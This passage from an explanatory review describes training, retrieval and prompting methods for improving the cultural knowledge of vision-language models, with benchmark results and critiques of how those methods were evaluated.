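Reporting disagreement requires more judgements per item than taking a vote. The 60% figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 people and about 22 with five. Yerukola and colleagues kept 21,743 judgements, each on a pair of pictures, which would cover only 217 pairs at 100 judgements each. A sensible compromise would be to ask a few people about every item and many more about the items on which those few disagree.

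## Training and system design that narrow the gap

Suppose a guest in Doha photographs the host's coffee pot and asks three models how to decline more coffee. The first misidentifies the pot as a teapot. The second recognises it but hasn't learned that guests gently shake the empty cup. The third has learned the custom but misidentifies the location as Turkey. Training on more pictures of coffee pots would help only the first model.

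Researchers have tried remedies for all these failures, and most report gains. But a model trained on one set of questions often improves on others made in the same way, because it learns their style as well as their content. Gains on a test that another team built are much better evidence that a remedy works.

### More pictures of local things

In *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025) built the CulturalGround training dataset from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They selected people, places, foods and other entities linked to 42 countries and downloaded pictures of each. They then used templates to turn the facts into questions and answers in 39 languages. A language model improved the wording while keeping the entity's name out of the question, and a vision-language model discarded items that didn't match their pictures.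 This produced about 22 million question–answer pairs.

The team trained an existing model, Pangea-7B, on 13 million of these pairs and 5 million multiple-choice questions. They mixed in 5.8 million general examples so the model would keep its other skills. The table compares the resulting model, CulturalPangea, with the original on seven outside benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Main task | Pangea-7B | CulturalPangea | Gain |
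|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERLIN | Recognising entities | 66.0 | 81.1 | 15.1 |
| XM100 | Writing captions | 29.7 | 36.9 | 7.2 |
| M3Exam | Multilingual questions | 42.0 | 46.7 | 4.7 |
| ALM-Bench | Cultural understanding | 59.9 | 63.5 | 3.6 |
| CVQA | Cultural understanding | 56.9 | 59.1 | 2.2 |
| MaRVL | Cultural understanding | 78.7 | 80.3 | 1.6 |
| MaXM | Multilingual questions | 53.3 | 53.9 | 0.6 |

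The average gain is 5.0 points, but only 3.3 without MERLIN and 2.5 on the three tests of cultural understanding. The training mix also included 90,000 samples from another dataset to improve entity recognition, so CulturalGround may not account for all of the gain on MERLIN. The paper describes CulturalPangea as the best open model on CVQA, but Llama-3.2-11B scores higher in the paper's own results, at 69.6.

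CulturalPangea's gains carried over to languages that CulturalGround doesn't cover. On ALM-Bench, it improved in all 17 of them, including Egyptian Arabic (4.7 points) and Saudi Arabic (2.4). Accuracy on heritage questions rose from 64.4% to 71.8%, a relative gain of 11.5%, compared with relative gains of 2.1% for religion and 0.7% for festivals. Nyandwi and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't represent social norms well. A typical question asks where the person in the picture was born, which doesn't teach a model customs such as how to refuse coffee.

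Early in training, scores on two multilingual tests of general skills fell by 2–3%, then rose above their starting level. Coverage remains uneven because richer countries such as Japan tend to have more entries and pictures in Wikidata.

MELLA's local knowledge comes from websites instead. Gao and colleagues combined 2.7 million pictures that had alt-text in the website's own language with 4.1 million that had machine-translated English descriptions. The translations are meant to teach the model to write full sentences.

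The researchers tuned two models separately for each of the eight languages and measured how often distinctive words from the alt-text appeared in the models' descriptions of new pictures. For InternVL2-8B, this keyword accuracy rose from 2.46% to 6.26% in Arabic and from 1.10% to 15.56% in Czech. Qwen2-VL-7B's rise in Arabic, from 1.56% to 2.23%, was within the reported margin of error. The scores are low partly because the measure is strict, and a correct description can use different words from the alt-text.

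Training on alt-text alone gave InternVL2-8B a slightly higher keyword accuracy in Arabic, 7.00%, but a score of only 2.81 on METEOR, which compares a description with a reference text. Training on the translations alone gave a METEOR score of 37.90, and training on both gave 29.78, so learning local names made the descriptions somewhat less fluent.

Volunteers preferred the tuned model's Arabic descriptions in 59.0% of comparisons and the original's in 22.3%. In Russian, they preferred the original's in 69.3%, even though the tuned model used the right names more often, raising keyword accuracy from 1.24% to 8.37%.

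MELLA's test pictures come from the same collection as its training data. Gao and colleagues found little overlap between individual pictures and say the test isn't meant to measure general ability. The results show that native captions can teach a model local names, but not that the model would do better on CVQA or in conversation.

### Training on norms

To teach models about conduct, Yerukola and colleagues built a training set, NormViz-Train, by adapting the method behind NormViz-Bench. They took norms from CANDLE, a collection of cultural statements extracted from web pages, and had GPT-4o remove any that also appeared in NormViz-Bench. An image generator drew the scenes, and GPT-4o explained what each of about 64,000 images showed and how that related to local custom. They then trained Qwen3-VL to write such an explanation before choosing a label.

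The table shows results before and after training. The first column of numbers is the percentage of picture pairs with both labels correct, and the others are F1 scores.

| Model | Both pictures correct | Expected | Offensive | Neutral | Real photos, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 14.9 → 27.7 | 59.7 → 60.5 | 12.1 → 29.8 | 41.3 → 62.6 | 28.2 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 19.6 → 26.7 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 19.3 → 35.0 | 50.5 → 57.1 | 32.6 → 35.9 |

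Both models overtook Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 25.3% on pairs. The smaller model's pair score rose by 15 to 25 points in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Argentina, one of the easier countries for most models, was the only country where its score fell, by 11.5 points. But its F1 on offensive conduct is still slightly below the roughly 31 it would get by calling everything offensive.

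The models may have learned how to take this test rather than the customs themselves, because the training and test norms differ but the question and the three answer options are the same. As a check, the researchers trained the models directly on the test's norms, using new pictures. On a smaller training set, this raised the 4B model's pair score only from 23.2% to 23.9%, and the 8B model's from 24.5% to 26.7%. If ignorance of those norms had been the main problem, teaching them should have helped much more.

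Yerukola and colleagues conclude that missing norms do not limit this kind of training. Much of the gain probably came from learning when to use each label, especially "neutral". The researchers report no results on an independent benchmark. CROSS would be a good choice because its questions don't require a verdict.

### A separate model to recall the norm

Models often know a custom but don't consider it when answering. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, address this with a second model that writes down the relevant norms first:

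norms = G(situation)

answer = R(situation, norms)

G generates norms, and R is the model that answers the user. When someone asks about sunscreen, for example, G may add that modest clothing is the norm in that place, and R can include this in its advice. R needs no further training, but the researchers trained G on 1,290 short situations based on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. In some situations the relevant act has not happened yet, in some a person follows the norm, and in others a person breaks it, so G has to recognise the same norm in all three cases.

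The table shows percentage scores on three text-only benchmarks from other teams, with Qwen3.5-4B as R and Qwen3.5-9B as G. Coverage is the share of answers that include at least one claim matching the reference norm. SOCIAL is a multiple-choice test.

| Help given to R | SafeWorld, coverage | CultureBank, coverage | SOCIAL, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 81.3 | 94.0 |
| Norms from untrained G | 72.7 | 67.7 | 94.6 |
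| Norms from untrained G, shown three examples | 74.1 | 74.9 | 94.8 |
| Norms from trained G | 76.8 | 81.6 | 97.7 |

On SafeWorld, 20 of the 24 points gained come from having the untrained 9B model write the norms. Human raters checked answers to 50 SafeWorld situations and found coverage of 51% without help, 73% with the trained generator and 75% with the untrained generator, which had been shown three examples. The last two figures are too close to tell apart. SafeWorld answers clearly improved when the norms were written down, but the evidence that the generator needs special training is weaker and comes mainly from the other two benchmarks and an automatic judge.

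The trained generator also raised SafeWorld coverage by 13.5 to 36.4 points for all fourteen answering models tested. Small models tended to gain the most. On SOCIAL, however, Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 99.3% to 98.9%.

A wrong or overly broad norm from G can make R's answer worse, and the method needs an extra model call for every question. Zhang and colleagues also warn that it could make a country seem culturally uniform or present a common practice as an obligation. Coverage cannot detect needless warnings about harmless conduct, so the green-hat questions about Saudi Arabia would be a useful additional test.

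NORMCRAFT works only with text. To use it with photographs, another model would first have to describe the picture, including the detail that matters.

### Fine-tuning on OASIS

Alam and colleagues tried to improve several steps at once by training Qwen2.5-3B-Omni on typed and spoken OASIS questions, with and without pictures. They trained it for one pass over about 2.75 million examples.

They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them:

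W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is one of the model's weight matrices, and B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. The rank r (here 16) limits how complex the change to W can be, and α (here 32) scales that change. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 4.2 million.

The table shows GPT-4.1's ratings of the open-ended answers to typed questions with pictures, on the ten-point scale.

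| Variety | Before training | After training | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.27 | 8.29 | 8.60 |
| MSA | 4.91 | 7.47 | 8.36 |
| Egyptian | 4.18 | 7.35 | 8.30 |
| Levantine | 4.32 | 7.56 | 8.39 |

These are large gains for a small model, which overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro in all four varieties. But the test questions came from the same pipeline as the training questions. The trained model's English answers were also closer to the reference answers than GPT-4.1's, scoring 0.78 against 0.73 on BERTScore, which measures text similarity. The model may have learned how OASIS answers usually sound, which would also help explain why it got 92% of the English multiple-choice questions right without seeing the pictures.

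Alam and colleagues report that the training helped most on spoken questions and transcripts. They don't test the model on an outside benchmark, so the gains could disappear on questions that local people wrote. For speech, the evidence for using a better recogniser in a cascade is clearer.

### Looking things up

A model can also consult a source when it answers, and the source is easier to update than the model. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RAVENEA*, using questions from CVQA and captions from another dataset. They matched the pictures with English Wikipedia articles, and people judged which articles were relevant to the culture shown.

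Across 17 VLMs, adding articles raised performance by an average of 6% on the questions and 11% on the captions. Smaller models gained most, and results varied widely by country. One caption measure checks only whether the caption names the right country or uses a word such as "Korean", so a model could score higher by copying the word from an article without understanding the picture any better.

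Finding the right article is itself difficult. After training on the human judgements, the best search model ranked a relevant article first for 72% of the pictures, up from 61%. People had helped select the articles, so a phone assistant searching the open web would probably do worse.

Bad search results can make a model's answers worse. When Zhang and colleagues gave the answering model norms retrieved by a keyword search of NORMCRAFT's training data, its coverage on CultureBank fell from 81.3% to 45.3%. Even a relevant note may not help if the model doesn't use it, as often happened with Gemma-3-12B when a note contradicted what it had learned about a pictured building. Wikipedia is also a better source for the name of a coffee pot than for unwritten rules about when to stop drinking.

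Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *VietMEAgent*, divide the work into stages for questions about Vietnam:

1. An object detector finds and labels things in the picture, such as *bánh xèo*, a savoury pancake.
2. Gemini 2.0 Pro turns the question into a short program, with steps such as identifying a food or explaining its significance.
3. The program looks up the detected objects in a knowledge base.
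4. The system writes an answer and marks the parts of the picture that support it.

This design lets a user see whether the system misidentified the food or looked up the wrong fact. The system's cultural accuracy was 0.723, compared with 0.356 for the best of three older systems. Most of the advantage came from the stored facts, since accuracy fell to 0.334 without the knowledge base but only to 0.645 without the program.

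The test of VietMEAgent used the team's own dataset, which catalogues only 156 cultural entities. If the knowledge base covers the same entities, the system may do much worse on anything else. Comparing it with Gemini 2.0 Pro answering the questions directly would be more informative than comparing it with older systems, since Gemini is part of VietMEAgent. Every question is about Vietnam, so the system never has to decide whose customs apply.

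### Stating the country

The simplest way to give a model cultural context is to tell it the user's country. In the test by Miao and colleagues, adding "I am from France" to a conversation helped most models choose the right units, though Llama still had trouble. Telling models to work out the user's background before answering also helped. The researchers note that units were a relatively safe test, because adapting other answers to a user's country can reinforce stereotypes or misjudge people with more than one culture.

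Naming a country in the prompt can also have unpredictable effects. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compares models' answers to survey questions about values with those of people in several countries. The table shows the distance between the two sets of answers before and after the prompt named the country. Lower numbers mean closer agreement.

| Country named | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 |
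|---|---|---|
| Japan | 252 → 98 | 255 → 253 |
| India | 168 → 81 | 187 → 128 |
| China | 258 → 180 | 237 → 181 |
| Iran | 154 → 126 | 202 → 203 |
| France | 153 → 209 | 205 → 159 |

Naming Japan in the prompt moved DeepSeek's answers much closer to Japanese ones. It hardly changed GPT-5's distance from Japanese answers, but increased its distance from American answers from 87 to 318. Naming France moved DeepSeek further from French answers. These were text-only questions about values, so the models might respond differently to a question about table manners.

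Adding cultural context to a prompt can introduce stereotypes, as happens in some image generators that rewrite a user's prompt before drawing the picture. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) traces most of the stereotyped content to this rewriting step. The rewriting added snow, pine and birch to prompts about Finland, even when they concerned politics or family life, and desert and palms to prompts about Saudi Arabia. India was a partial exception, because the image models also added stereotypes. A VLM that silently expands "a question from Saudi Arabia" into a longer cultural description could have the same problem.

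### Asking when the setting is unclear

A model can ask which country the user is in instead of guessing. But *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that models rarely ask, even though they can often recognise an ambiguous question when told to look for ambiguity. Retrieved documents made their answers more accurate but also made them less likely to ask for missing information, whether or not the question was ambiguous. An assistant that retrieves an article on Turkish coffee may therefore never check whether the user is in Turkey.

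*Clarify or Answer* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a system to decide whether to answer a question about a picture or ask a clarifying question. Each ambiguous example lacks one fact, such as the location, the cultural background or the relationship between people. Half the examples are ambiguous and half are complete, so a system that always asks, or never does, can't score well. Real questions can lack more than one fact. Whether someone should wear a black kimono to a funeral, for example, may depend on both the country and how close the person was to the deceased.

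Testing on an even split of questions that do and don't need clarification also understates how much of a nuisance a model's requests would be in practice. Suppose a model asks for clarification on 90% of questions that need it and 10% of those that don't. On the even split, 90% of the model's requests are justified. If only 5% of real questions need clarification, 1,000 questions produce 45 justified requests and 95 unnecessary ones.

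Wang and Suresh warn that frequent requests may particularly burden newcomers and international students, who may not know the local terms needed to answer. A model can avoid that burden by stating which country it assumes. For example, "If you're in Qatar, shake the cup gently" takes no extra turn and lets a guest in Istanbul notice that the model has assumed the wrong country.
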